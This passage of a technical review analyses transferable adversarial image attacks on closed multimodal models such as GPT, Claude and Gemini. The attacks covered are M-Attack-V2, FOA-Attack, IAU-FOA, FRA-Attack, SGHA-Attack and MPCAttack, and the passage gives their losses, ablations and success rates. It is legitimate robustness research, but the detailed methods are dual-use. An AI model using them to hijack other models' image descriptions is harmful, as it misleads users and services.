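A small shift between crops can change most of what each patch contains. Two crops 160 pixels wide, one 8 pixels to the right of the other, share 95% of their content. Enlarging them to 224 pixels turns the shift into 11.2 pixels, which is 70% of a 16-pixel patch. Each patch in the second crop then shares only 30% of its content with the patch in the same position in the first.

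ResNet-50's gradients are more stable because a convolutional network slides the same small filters across the picture in overlapping windows. If the content moves, the features and the gradient mostly move with it, so a given pixel of the original picture gets a similar gradient from both crops. The match is imperfect because the network also skips positions as it shrinks the picture. Zhao and colleagues describe vision transformers' gradients as spike-like, with large values at isolated places.

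### Two kinds of crop

M-Attack crops the source and the target in the same way, although a source crop only changes the view being altered, while a target crop moves the goal. Zhao and colleagues write the problem so that the two are separate:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\cos\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is a random crop of the source, and $y$ is an embedding drawn from a set that represents the target's content. The attacker wants many different source crops, because the perturbation has to work in all of them. The embeddings $y$ should stay close together, because switching between different parts of the target adds noise without making the perturbation work in more views.

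For the source, M-Attack-V2 draws $K=10$ crops at every step and averages their gradients:

$$\hat g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k$$

M-Attack-V2 replaces M-Attack's random crops of the target image, which could discard half its area, with milder changes. It keeps at least 90% of the area, flips the image left to right half the time and rotates it by up to 15 degrees.

### Similar pictures as extra targets

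Mild changes give less variety, so the attack adds two auxiliary targets. It takes them from the MS-COCO training photographs, choosing the two whose CLIP embeddings are most similar to the target's. If the target shows a dog on a beach, these might show other dogs on sand. With $y_0$ as the embedding of the target, $y_1,\dots,y_P$ as those of the auxiliary pictures and $T_k$ as one source crop, the attack maximises

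$$\cos\big(f(T_k(x+\delta)),y_0\big)+\frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\cos\big(f(T_k(x+\delta)),y_p\big)$$

With $\lambda=0.3$ and $P=2$, each auxiliary picture has a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the target. A larger $\lambda$ adds variety but can pull the result away from what the target shows.

Zhao and colleagues support this choice with a bound on drift, the distance between the embedding the attack aims at in a given step and the embedding of the unaltered target. Suppose that changing a picture moves its embedding by at most $L$ times the size of the change. A large crop that changes the target by $a$ then causes a drift of at most $La$. An auxiliary picture at embedding distance $d$ from the target, changed by a smaller amount $b$, causes a drift of at most $Lb+d$.

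The auxiliary picture has the smaller upper limit on drift only if it is similar enough. With $L=1$, $a=0.5$ and $b=0.1$, the limits are 0.5 and $0.1+d$, so $d$ must be below 0.4. For embeddings of length 1, that requires a cosine similarity above 0.92. Even then, the actual drift could still be larger for the auxiliary picture, because these are only upper limits.

The universal attack by Lu and colleagues reduces the same noise by using several views of a single target, so it needs no extra images.

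### Momentum as a memory of earlier crops

M-Attack-V2 feeds the averaged gradient $\hat g_i$ into a running average:

$$m_i=0.9\,m_{i-1}+0.1\,\hat g_i$$

In the momentum average, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one from ten steps ago 0.035. Since each gradient came from a different set of crops, Zhao and colleagues interpret momentum as replaying past crops and call it patch momentum.

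The replay helps most near the edges of the picture. In the earlier example, one such pixel lay inside only about a quarter of the possible crops, so M-Attack's single crop would miss it in about three steps out of four. Ten crops would all miss it in about 6% of steps, and momentum would keep changing it even in those steps. The drawback is that the replayed gradients are out of date, because they were computed on earlier versions of the altered picture.

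The attack then applies Adam, an optimiser that divides the running average of each pixel value's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. A pixel value with a steady gradient moves by about the full step size of 1.275, whether that gradient is large or small. A pixel value whose gradient keeps switching between +5 and −5 barely moves, whereas plain sign steps would push it back and forth by a full step each time. Adam also keeps the isolated spikes from dominating.

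### How much noise the averaging removes

Let $\mu$ be the expected gradient over all possible crops, $\sigma^2$ the average squared distance of a single crop's gradient from $\mu$, and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the deviations of two crops. The squared error of the average expands into $K$ squares, which average $\sigma^2$ each, and $K(K-1)$ cross products, which Zhao and colleagues bound by $\bar\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $K^2$ gives

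$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

For example, if $\sigma^2=1$ and $\bar\rho=0.04$, one crop has a variance of 1. The bound is $0.1+0.036=0.136$ for ten crops and about 0.05 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.04 however many crops are used, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten.

In the earlier model of a crop's gradient, the part specific to one view was about three times as long as the part shared by all views. Averaging ten crops would reduce the view-specific part to 1.1 times the length of the shared part, and averaging a hundred would reduce it to 0.7 times.

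To handle the cross products, the derivation assumes that the alignment of two deviations is unrelated to their size. If large deviations also tend to align, the true variance can exceed the bound. But if the attacker draws the crops independently, the cross products average zero and the variance is exactly $\sigma^2/K$, with no floor.

None of this proves that the image will transfer, because the average converges on $\mu$, which is still the gradient of the surrogates. If the surrogates share a peculiarity that shows up in every crop, averaging preserves it. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* retested M-Attack-V2 with a single CLIP encoder in place of three, and the attack succeeded on only 7% of pictures with GPT-5.4, 13% with Claude and 7% with Gemini. M-Attack-V2 still did better than M-Attack, which succeeded on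 1–2%, but its steadier gradients could not make up for the missing encoders.

When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of crops, $K$, success peaked at around 10 to 20 and then declined. They suggest that averaging over too many crops removes useful noise, which keeps the perturbation from fitting the surrogates too closely. The bound falls steadily as $K$ rises, so it cannot explain the decline.

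### Removing one part at a time

An ablation on two older models gives the success rates below. All versions of M-Attack-V2 use its four encoders, and M-Attack uses its usual three:

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 83% | 37% |
| Full M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 67% |
| Without crop averaging | 92% | 66% |
| Without auxiliary targets | 93% | 62% |
| Without either | 93% | 62% |
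| Without patch momentum | 96% | 66% |

Crop averaging and auxiliary targets may be the principal mechanisms for reducing variance, as Zhao and colleagues say, but they account for only a small part of the gain in success rate. With both removed, the attack still beats M-Attack by 10 points on Gemini and 25 on Claude, compared with 14 and 30 for the full version. Most of the improvement in this test must therefore come from the other changes, the new encoders and the optimiser. With 100 pictures, differences of 1 to 5 points could also be chance.

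Keyword matching shows a somewhat larger effect on Gemini, where removing the two parts lowered the share of descriptions with at least half the keywords from 72% to 62%. On Claude 3.7, the share fell from 32% to 22% without auxiliary targets but only to 31% without both parts, which again points to sampling error.

The evidence on momentum is mixed. Removing it cost a single point on each model here, and the October revision, which repeats the ablation on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, also contains a case in which removing it did no harm. A comparison of update rules, with the rest of M-Attack-V2 in place, shows the same inconsistency:

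| Update rule | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | 98% | 46% | 90% |
| Sign steps with momentum | 96% | 57% | 87% |
| Adam | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack benefits from momentum even with sign steps. Their results support this on Claude, but success is slightly lower with momentum on the other two models. Adam does best on all three. On Claude, removing patch momentum hardly changed success, while replacing Adam with sign steps lowered it by 21 points, so Adam's scaling of each pixel's step may matter more than its memory of past gradients.

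Momentum may help more in attacks that do less averaging, though this doesn't fully explain the results. If momentum replays earlier crops, it should add less when each step already averages ten crops. FRA-Attack follows the pipeline of FOA-Attack, an M-Attack successor that also matches patch tokens. In the FRA-Attack paper, removing momentum from the attack's sign steps lowered average success on three commercial models from 60% to 38%. But adding momentum to M-Attack, which uses one crop, helped on only one of three models.

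### Retests by other groups

The same paper gives better evidence for crop averaging than the original ablation does. It compares M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on 1,000 image pairs, with a similarity threshold of 0.5. It turns off the retrieval of auxiliary targets because the other attacks receive only one target image. According to its setup, the attacks it runs use the same three CLIP encoders and the same sign steps with momentum. M-Attack-V2 still raised the success rate from 23.4% to 37.9% on GPT-5.4, from 49.2% to 64.5% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26.8% to 47.5% on Gemini 3 Flash.

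If both attacks used those common settings, the gains of 14 to 21 points must come mainly from crop averaging and the milder changes to the target. Those gains are much larger than the 1 to 5 points in the original ablation. The stricter threshold may partly explain the difference, since it is hard to measure what any one part adds when an attack already succeeds on 97% of pictures.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, ran the attack with its default settings on a similar set of 1,000 pairs. They measured 36.9% on GPT-5.4, almost the same as the 37.9% without auxiliary targets. The two tests may differ in their pairs and encoders, but they suggest the auxiliary targets contribute little.

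### Steps and computing time

M-Attack-V2 does better after 100 steps than M-Attack does after 500, and it comes close to its own best result by step 300.

M-Attack-V2 also tolerates smaller steps. With a step size of 0.25, M-Attack's success on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 83% to 55%, while M-Attack-V2's fell from 97% to 89%. M-Attack-V2's perturbation is also larger, changing each pixel value by about 10 on average instead of 8. Both results would be expected if successive steps point in similar directions more often.

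M-Attack-V2 takes fewer steps than M-Attack but uses more computation. Its 100 steps use ten crops each, and each crop passes through four encoders, for a total of 4,000 passes. M-Attack's 500 steps use one crop each and three encoders, for a total of 1,500. The comparison shows that averaging gradients makes each step more effective, but not that ten crops in one step work better than ten steps with one crop each.

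Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 with two crops per step, rather than the default ten, takes 9.4% longer than M-Attack, at 24 seconds per image instead of 22 on an RTX 4090. They estimate that the number of operations per step is proportional to $K(3+P)$ for $K$ crops and $P$ auxiliary pictures, compared with 3 for M-Attack. With two auxiliary pictures, this gives 10 for two crops and 50 for ten, or about 3 and 17 times as many operations as M-Attack on the same encoders. Time rises far less than the operation count because a graphics card can process many crops at once.

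Wang and colleagues measured a larger difference on an A100, where M-Attack took 105 seconds per image and M-Attack-V2 took 140. This increase of a third is probably closer to what an attacker would see with the default settings, though it depends on the GPU and on how many images run together.

The two-crop version, which uses less compute, gained 13 points over M-Attack on Claude 3.7, less than half of the full attack's 30. This is hard to reconcile with the ablation, in which removing crop averaging altogether lowered the score on the same model by only one point. The two-crop runs may have used different encoders or another optimiser, so the ablation and the timing test do not show how many crops are worth the extra compute.

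## Matching image patches and intermediate layers, as in FOA-Attack

M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 compare the altered picture with the target using one summary vector per encoder. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends M-Attack to the patch tokens. Its method, FOA-Attack, groups each picture's patch tokens into a few clusters, then matches the altered picture's clusters to the target's in the way that gives the smallest total distance between them.

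### What the global token leaves out

An attack that matches only the global token, as AttackVLM does, can leave the source picture's content in the patch tokens, which most vision-language models pass to the language model. A CLIP encoder with 16×16-pixel patches produces 196 patch tokens for a 224×224 picture.

Patch tokens are harder to match because neighbouring tokens are largely redundant and there is no given correspondence between patches of the adversarial image and patches of the target. Matching them by position would also force the attack to copy the target's layout, which a description of the target seldom depends on.

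An attack can also match vectors from the layers before the last. In a vision transformer, shallow layers hold low-level patterns and deeper ones hold more of the meaning, as Wang, Luo and colleagues note in *SGHA-Attack* (2026). If an attack matches only the last layer, the perturbation can reach the target's embedding in a way that works only on the surrogate. Matching several layers rules out some of these perturbations.

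Attacks on classifiers used intermediate layers long before this. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Inkawhich and colleagues moved a picture's activations at one layer towards those of a target picture, and found that the choice of layer affected transfer. Self-Universality, which added random crops to targeted attacks on classifiers, also uses an intermediate layer, but compares its outputs for two versions of the same altered picture.

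### Matching clusters by optimal transport

FOA-Attack's global loss is $1-\cos(u,v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are the global tokens of the altered picture and the target. For the local loss, the k-means algorithm sorts each picture's patch tokens into $n$ clusters of similar vectors, and the attack keeps only each cluster's average. To match clusters, the attack measures the distance between cluster $i$ of the altered picture and cluster $j$ of the target as $C_{ij}=1-\cos(a_i,b_j)$, where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their averages.

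Optimal transport treats the clusters as piles of equal mass and looks for the cheapest way to move one set onto the other:

$$\min_{\pi\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\pi_{ij}=\frac1n\ \text{for every } i,\quad \sum_i\pi_{ij}=\frac1n\ \text{for every } j$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$. Suppose that the target shows a dog on sand, and that each picture has two clusters with these costs:

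| Altered picture | Dog | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Cluster 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Each cluster has a mass of 0.5. Matching cluster 1 to the dog and cluster 2 to the sand has a total cost of $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.2=0.15$. The crossed matching has a total cost of $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.7=0.75$, so the attack uses the first matching and changes the pixels to reduce its two costs further.

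Matching each cluster to its nearest counterpart would give the same result here. But if cluster 2 had costs of 0.2 for the dog and 0.4 for the sand, nearest matching would pair both clusters with the dog, and the loss would never push any part of the picture towards sand. Transport has to send half the mass to each target cluster, so it matches cluster 2 to the sand, at a total cost of 0.25. Because every cluster has the same mass, a small object that fills ten patches counts as much as a background that fills 150.

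The attack solves the problem approximately with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which smooths the solution by putting some mass on higher-cost matches. With the paper's smoothing setting of 0.1, 0.25% of the mass in the table would go to crossed pairs, and the total cost would be 0.151 instead of 0.15. The smoothing matters more when the costs are close together, as they may be early in an attack. If the uncrossed pairs cost 0.85 and the crossed ones 0.90, only 62% of the mass would go to the uncrossed pairs.

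For each encoder, the full loss is the global loss plus 0.2 times the transport cost, which is the local part. Jia and colleagues found that a larger weight on the local part slightly reduced success. They use the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack and, like AdvDiffVLM, give more weight at each step to the encoders whose match is improving slowly.

### How much of the gain comes from patch matching

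On 1,000 pairs of pictures, with a budget of 16 and a similarity threshold of 0.5, FOA-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o 75% of the time, compared with 60% for M-Attack. The rates were 53% and 45% on Gemini 2.0, and 12% and 6% on Claude 3.5. GPT-4o's descriptions also contained more of the target's detail with FOA-Attack. In a test on 100 pictures, 27% included all three of the target's keywords, compared with 13% for M-Attack.

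An ablation on 100 pictures removed one part at a time:

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 73% | 10% |
| FOA-Attack | 81% | 16% |
| Without the global loss | 78% | 14% |
| Without the local loss | 76% | 12% |
| With equal encoder weights | 79% | 13% |
| One pass with three clusters | 76% | 12% |

The last row comes from a separate test in the same paper and affects how to interpret the other rows. FOA-Attack first uses three clusters and, if the attack fails, tries again with five. With a single pass, it beats M-Attack by only 3 points on GPT-4o and 2 on Claude 3.5, and it does no better than the version without the local loss. Most of the improvement in this test depends on the second try. More clusters may help on difficult pictures, but any attack that uses random crops could gain from another attempt, and the comparison gives M-Attack only one. The retry also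 raised the time for 100 pictures from 113 minutes to 217, while M-Attack took 90.

To retry, the attacker also has to know that the first image failed. If the attacker learns this from the victim model's answer, the attack uses queries and is no longer a pure transfer attack.

Later comparisons put FOA-Attack's lead at about half of what the original paper found. Two come from papers on its successors, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, which presents FRA-Attack, and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, which presents IAU-FOA. The table averages success over the commercial models in each test, all on 1,000 pairs:

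| Test | Victim models | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 5 | 36.2% | 46.7% | 10.5 points |
| FRA-Attack paper | 6 | 34.7% | 39.5% | 4.8 points |
| IAU-FOA paper | 6 | 34.8% | 39.7% | 4.9 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 points |

In the rerun by Zhao and colleagues, FOA-Attack succeeded on 44% of 100 pictures with GPT-6 Astra and M-Attack on 40%, a gap that could easily be chance. On 1,000 pairs, the rates were 36% and 28%, a gap unlikely to be chance. The rerun used adversarial images that FOA-Attack's developers had released for those pairs, so a faulty reimplementation cannot have lowered the method's success rate.

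GPT-6 Luna is an exception, with FOA-Attack succeeding on 24% of pictures and M-Attack on 32% in a test of 1,000 pairs. M-Attack also did better on keyword matching. Across four step sizes, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-6 Luna ranged from 21% to 41% with no steady trend, so small changes in an attack can have large and unpredictable effects on this model.

In its published results, FOA-Attack improves on crop matching by roughly 3 to 5 points, and some of that may come from its encoder weights and retries. The crops themselves had a much larger effect, raising success on GPT-4o from 5% to 93%, though at a looser threshold. M-Attack-V2 also gained more than FOA-Attack did, by averaging over many crops without matching patches. One reason for FOA-Attack's smaller gain may be that crop matching already captures some local detail, since the global token of a crop describes one region of the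 picture. Patch matching also doesn't replace an ensemble. The FRA-Attack paper measured only 3–7% success for FOA-Attack with a single CLIP encoder as the surrogate.

### Looser matching and changes of lighting, in IAU-FOA

IAU-FOA, which Jia and colleagues developed from FOA-Attack, weights the local loss at 2.0 instead of 0.2 and uses ten clusters from the start. It also lets the transport plan leave out part of a cluster that has no good counterpart in the target. For example, a patch of plain sky may resemble nothing in a picture of a kitchen, but ordinary transport must still match all of it to something. The resulting gradient may follow a chance resemblance on the surrogate.

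The attack therefore replaces the fixed masses with penalties. Apart from the smoothing term, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}C_{ij}+\sum_i\rho_i\,d\Big(\sum_j\pi_{ij},\frac1n\Big)+\rho\sum_j d\Big(\sum_i\pi_{ij},\frac1n\Big)$$

where $d(x,y)=x\log(x/y)-x+y$ is zero when a cluster sends or receives exactly its assigned mass. The penalty $\rho_i$ is proportional to the cluster's similarity to its best counterpart, and $\rho$, which is 0.2, is the average penalty.

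For example, suppose two clusters of the altered picture each have an assigned mass of 0.5, best similarities to the target of 0.9 and 0.3, and penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.1. If the well-matched cluster sends only half its mass, its matching cost falls by $0.25\times0.1=0.025$, but it incurs a penalty of 0.023, for a net reduction of only 0.002. If the poorly matched cluster does the same, its matching cost falls by $0.25\times0.7=0.175$, with a penalty of 0.008. These figures leave out the penalty on the target's side. The attack then rescales the plan to a total mass of 1, which shifts the loss towards clusters that already resemble part of the target. TarVRoM-Attack, the universal attack, weights its clusters for the same reason.

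The other new part, visual-invariance augmentation, imitates changes in lighting. At each step the attack makes five copies of the altered picture, multiplies their pixel values by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 respectively, and multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. For example, a brightness factor of 0.5 and colour factors of 1.2, 0.8 and 1 change a pixel's red, green and blue values from 100, 120 and 80 to 60, 48 and 40. The attack then averages the gradients from the five copies.

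IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on 1,000 pairs and six commercial models. With the same five surrogates, MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method, averaged 58.9%, M-Attack-V2 53.7% and FOA-Attack 39.7%. On five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% and MPCAttack 45.2%.

The ablation used 100 pairs and the same six models as the main test:

| Version of IAU-FOA | Average success |
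|---|---|
| Full | 85.5% |
| Without the local loss | 69.2% |
| Ordinary transport, with fixed masses | 81.2% |
| Without changes of lighting | 67.5% |
| With equal encoder weights | 80.0% |

Removing the local loss lowers IAU-FOA's score by 16 points, far more than in FOA-Attack's ablation. This is the best evidence that patch matching can add a lot to an attack. The larger weight and the ten clusters may explain the difference, though IAU-FOA also uses two surrogates that FOA-Attack did not.

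The case for looser transport is weaker. Looser transport raises success by 4.3 points over fixed masses, but using eight clusters instead of ten lowers success by more than that, to 79.3%. On three of the models, loosening every cluster equally gave 82.0%, compared with 82.3% for fixed masses, so any benefit must come from adjusting the penalties to the quality of the match.

Most of the gain from changing the lighting is not specific to lighting. Admix, which blends in other pictures and also uses five copies, reached 81.8%, a gain of 14 points compared with 18 for lighting changes. Averaging several gradients per step probably explains part of the shared gain. In M-Attack, colour changes worked poorly in place of crops, but that test did not try adding them to other transformations.

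IAU-FOA also reverses FOA-Attack's rule for weighting encoders, giving more weight to those whose match is improving quickly. Both papers report that their rule beats equal weights, but in the IAU-FOA paper even random weights beat equal ones by 1.7 points. Both rules also change the weights only slightly at each step. In FOA-Attack, an encoder whose loss has just fallen by 5% gets about 5% less weight than one whose loss has not changed. On this evidence, it's hard to accept either paper's explanation of why its rule helps.

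The IAU-FOA paper also gives a proof that transport can help, but only for ordinary transport and under strong assumptions. Suppose that each cluster has one correct counterpart and that every wrong match costs at least $\Delta$ more. With $K$ clusters and a smoothing of $\varepsilon$, the share of mass on wrong matches is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\log K}{\Delta}$$

For ten clusters, a smoothing of 0.1 and a gap of 0.5, this gives 46%, compared with 90% if the attack spread the mass evenly. The proof then assumes that improving the correct matches on the surrogate also moves the victim model towards the target, while improving the wrong ones does not. This is close to assuming transfer, so the evidence for transfer has to come from the experiments.

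### Fine differences between patches, in FRA-Attack

The FRA-Attack paper argues against clustering patch tokens at all. A cluster's centre is an average of similar patch tokens, so it tends to repeat the broad content that the global token already holds. K-means can also give different clusters from different random starts, so the attack's objective can change between steps.

FRA-Attack instead applies the discrete cosine transform, which the spectrum attack SSA uses on pixels, to the sequence of patch tokens. With $e_0,\dots,e_{P-1}$ as the tokens, component $k$ is

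$$F_k=\sum_{m=0}^{P-1}e_m\cos\Big[\frac{\pi}{P}\Big(m+\frac12\Big)k\Big]$$

If all the tokens were identical, every component except $F_0$ would be zero. The attack discards the components below $k=10$, which removes what many patches share, leaving the features that distinguish them. It then matches the ten strongest remaining components to the target's by optimal transport.

However, the transform does not cleanly separate broad layout from fine detail, because the tokens are ordered row by row. In a 14 × 14 grid, a difference between the left and right halves repeats every 14 tokens and appears at $k=28$, so the attack can keep it. An equally broad difference between the top and bottom halves appears mostly near $k=1$, and the attack discards it.

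FRA-Attack's second filter works on the gradient at the pixels and weakens fine patterns instead of keeping them, on the idea that the finest parts of a gradient mostly reflect the surrogate's peculiarities. With $d$ running from 0 for uniform brightness to 1 for the finest pattern, the filter multiplies each component by $(1-d)^{1.5}$. A broad pattern at $d=0.1$ keeps 85% of its strength, and one at $d=0.5$ keeps 35%.

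On 1,000 pairs, FRA-Attack averaged 59.9% on six commercial models, compared with 53.3% for M-Attack-V2 without its auxiliary targets and 39.5% for FOA-Attack. Its lead over M-Attack-V2 ranged from 1.5 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 12 points on Claude Opus 4.6.

The ablation leaves most of the lead over FOA-Attack unexplained:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
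| FOA-Attack | 27.3% | 51.3% | 30.9% |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Without frequency matching | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |
| Without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |

Removing frequency matching lowers FRA-Attack's score by 3 to 6 points. Removing the gradient filter lowers it by 4 to 6 points on two models and raises it slightly on Gemini. With only one of these parts removed, FRA-Attack still beats FOA-Attack by an average of at least 17 points. The two parts may have similar effects, so that each compensates when the other is missing. The lead may also come from another part of the setup, such as FRA-Attack's three-stage random cropping. Testing FRA-Attack with both parts removed would distinguish these explanations.

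The choice of high frequencies also lacks a direct test, since no version matched low frequencies instead. Moving the cutoff between 5 and 20 changed average success by less than a percentage point. The exponent of the gradient filter matters more. In a test on 100 pairs and six models, success was 62.8% without a filter, 60.5% with an exponent of 0.5, 69.0% with 1.5 and 63.0% with 2. The test used victim models, so an attacker who could not try several exponents on the victim might gain less from the filter.

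### Matching several layers, in SGHA-Attack

SGHA-Attack matches features from earlier layers of the encoder. Wang and colleagues use Stable Diffusion to generate many images from a target sentence, then keep the five most similar to the sentence according to the surrogate model. These anchor images provide several versions of the target instead of one. The attack averages them with weights that depend on their similarity to the sentence, but at the paper's settings the weights are almost equal, because a difference of 0.1 in similarity changes an image's weight by only 2%.

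For a CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, the attack compares layers 7, 9 and 11:

$$\sum_{l\in\{7,9,11\}}\Big[1-\cos(u^l,\hat u^l)+0.7\,\big(1-\cos(p^l,\hat p^l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $u^l$ is the altered picture's global token at layer $l$, $p^l$ is the average of its patch tokens, and $\hat u^l$ and $\hat p^l$ are the same vectors averaged over the anchors. Averaging the patch tokens avoids deciding which patches correspond, but it discards the differences between patches that FOA-Attack and FRA-Attack try to match. SGHA-Attack therefore compares patches in less detail than FOA-Attack, though it matches features at more layers.

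The full loss also compares the final embedding with the anchors and with the sentence, and it compares the intermediate global tokens with the text encoder's tokens at the same depth. The attack compares image and text tokens at layer 7 using projections that CLIP learned for its last layer, so these comparisons may be less meaningful than those at the last layer.

At a budget of 8, SGHA-Attack made LLaVA describe the target in 96% of cases, compared with 61% for AttackVLM's image matching. On the larger LLaVA-NeXT the rates were 73% and 16%. On commercial models, Wang and colleagues added their losses to M-Attack, with three CLIP encoders, a budget of 16 and 100 pairs:

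| Victim model | M-Attack | M-Attack with SGHA-Attack's losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 45% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 7% | 26% |

The gains of 19 to 32 points are far larger than FOA-Attack's and too large to be due to chance. But the added losses use the anchors and the target sentence as well as the intermediate layers, so the table does not show how much the layers alone contribute.

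In their M-Attack-V2 comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran SGHA-Attack at the same budget and also with three CLIP encoders. It succeeded on only 1–4% of pictures across six commercial models from late 2026. The original anchor pictures were not available, so the researchers used the fallback in the official code, which takes the target image itself as the only anchor.

The missing anchors are unlikely to explain a result this low, because M-Attack and FOA-Attack also aim at a single target image and succeed far more often on the same models. A lack of cropping is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues used M-Attack's crops to get the gains they report on commercial models, whereas Zhao and colleagues say they ran the official SGHA-Attack objective averaged over three encoders and don't mention crops. AttackVLM, which doesn't crop either, does about as badly on these models.

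If that is right, the two results do not conflict. The rerun shows that matching several layers cannot replace random crops, but it doesn't test whether adding intermediate-layer losses improves an attack that already uses random crops. Researchers could test this by running M-Attack on current models with and without those losses, keeping the anchors, target sentence and encoders the same.

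## Choosing which surrogate models to combine, as in MPCAttack

FOA-Attack and M-Attack both did much worse with one CLIP encoder than with three, so matching more features on one encoder does not make up for having fewer encoders. An image that fools several encoders is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them, but only if their quirks differ. MPCAttack therefore combines encoders trained in different ways.

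Victim models also use different image encoders. Zhang and colleagues, who tested Grounding-Driven Attack, list CLIP as the encoder in LLaVA, the variant EVA-CLIP in BLIP-2, and other designs in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents with price limits, gives a rough estimate of how much an encoder mismatch lowers the success rate. Its attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternVL's encoder. The paper describes this test as preliminary and the figures as rounded.

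### Transfer between ten encoders

To choose surrogates for M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues computed adversarial images on each of ten encoders, then measured how close their embeddings came to the target's on the other nine. Encoders differ in how similar they rate unrelated pictures, so the scores are best compared within a column. "LAION" marks CLIP encoders trained on the public LAION collection instead of OpenAI's private data:

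| Images made on | OpenAI CLIP, 32-pixel patches | OpenAI CLIP, 16-pixel | LAION CLIP, 14-pixel | DINOv2 base, 14-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, 14-pixel | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| LAION CLIP, 14-pixel | 0.37 | 0.55 | – | 0.24 |
| OpenAI CLIP, 16-pixel | 0.37 | – | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| LAION CLIP, 16-pixel | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI CLIP, 32-pixel | – | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
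| LAION CLIP, 32-pixel | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| DINOv2 small, 14-pixel | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Patch size matters most in the first column. The other encoder with 32-pixel patches scores 0.58, and no encoder with smaller patches scores above 0.39. The training goal matters most in the last column. DINOv2 learns without captions, and images made on CLIP encoders score at most 0.24 on it, even when the patches are the same size. Training data may have an effect in the third column, where LAION encoders score 0.49 to 0.51 and OpenAI's score 0.40 to 0.43. That effect does not appear when the target is OpenAI's encoder with 14-pixel patches.

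Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer across patch sizes is the hardest kind. The scores support this in only one direction, because images made on 32-pixel encoders transfer to OpenAI's 16-pixel encoder about as well as images made on another 16-pixel encoder. Transfer from CLIP to DINOv2 looks at least as hard as transfer across patch sizes.

### Pairs of surrogates on commercial models

Zhao and colleagues then ran M-Attack-V2 with pairs of surrogates that had the same patch size:

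| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel | 79% | 70% | 59% |

The last two rows are the cleanest test of patch size, because each pair has one OpenAI encoder and one LAION encoder of the same general design. Moving from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches raised success on Claude 3.7 by 54 points and lowered it on the other two models by 17 and 32 points. Claude 3.7's encoder may use large patches, or Anthropic may process images in a way that removes fine patterns, but outsiders cannot check either guess.

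This result helps explain why M-Attack-V2 kept most of its lead on Claude 3.7 when the ablation removed crop averaging or auxiliary targets. Two of its four encoders have 32-pixel patches, compared with one of M-Attack's three. On Claude 3.7, those two encoders alone do as well as all four, which reach 67%. Adding the other two, with 14-pixel and 16-pixel patches, raises success from 79% to 99% on GPT-4o and from 59% to 97% on Gemini. A mixed ensemble therefore helps an attacker who does not know which patch size suits the victim model.

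Beyond that, the exact mixture matters less. Zhao and colleagues tried six sets of four, all containing the 32-pixel pair. The sets scored 97–99% on GPT-4o, 59–73% on Claude 3.7 and 90–97% on Gemini. With 100 pictures, most of these differences could be chance. The set they chose stands out mainly on the strictest keyword test with GPT-4o, where it scored 40% against 19–28% for the others. They chose it using results from these three models, so its scores on later models are a fairer test.

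### How MPCAttack joins its features

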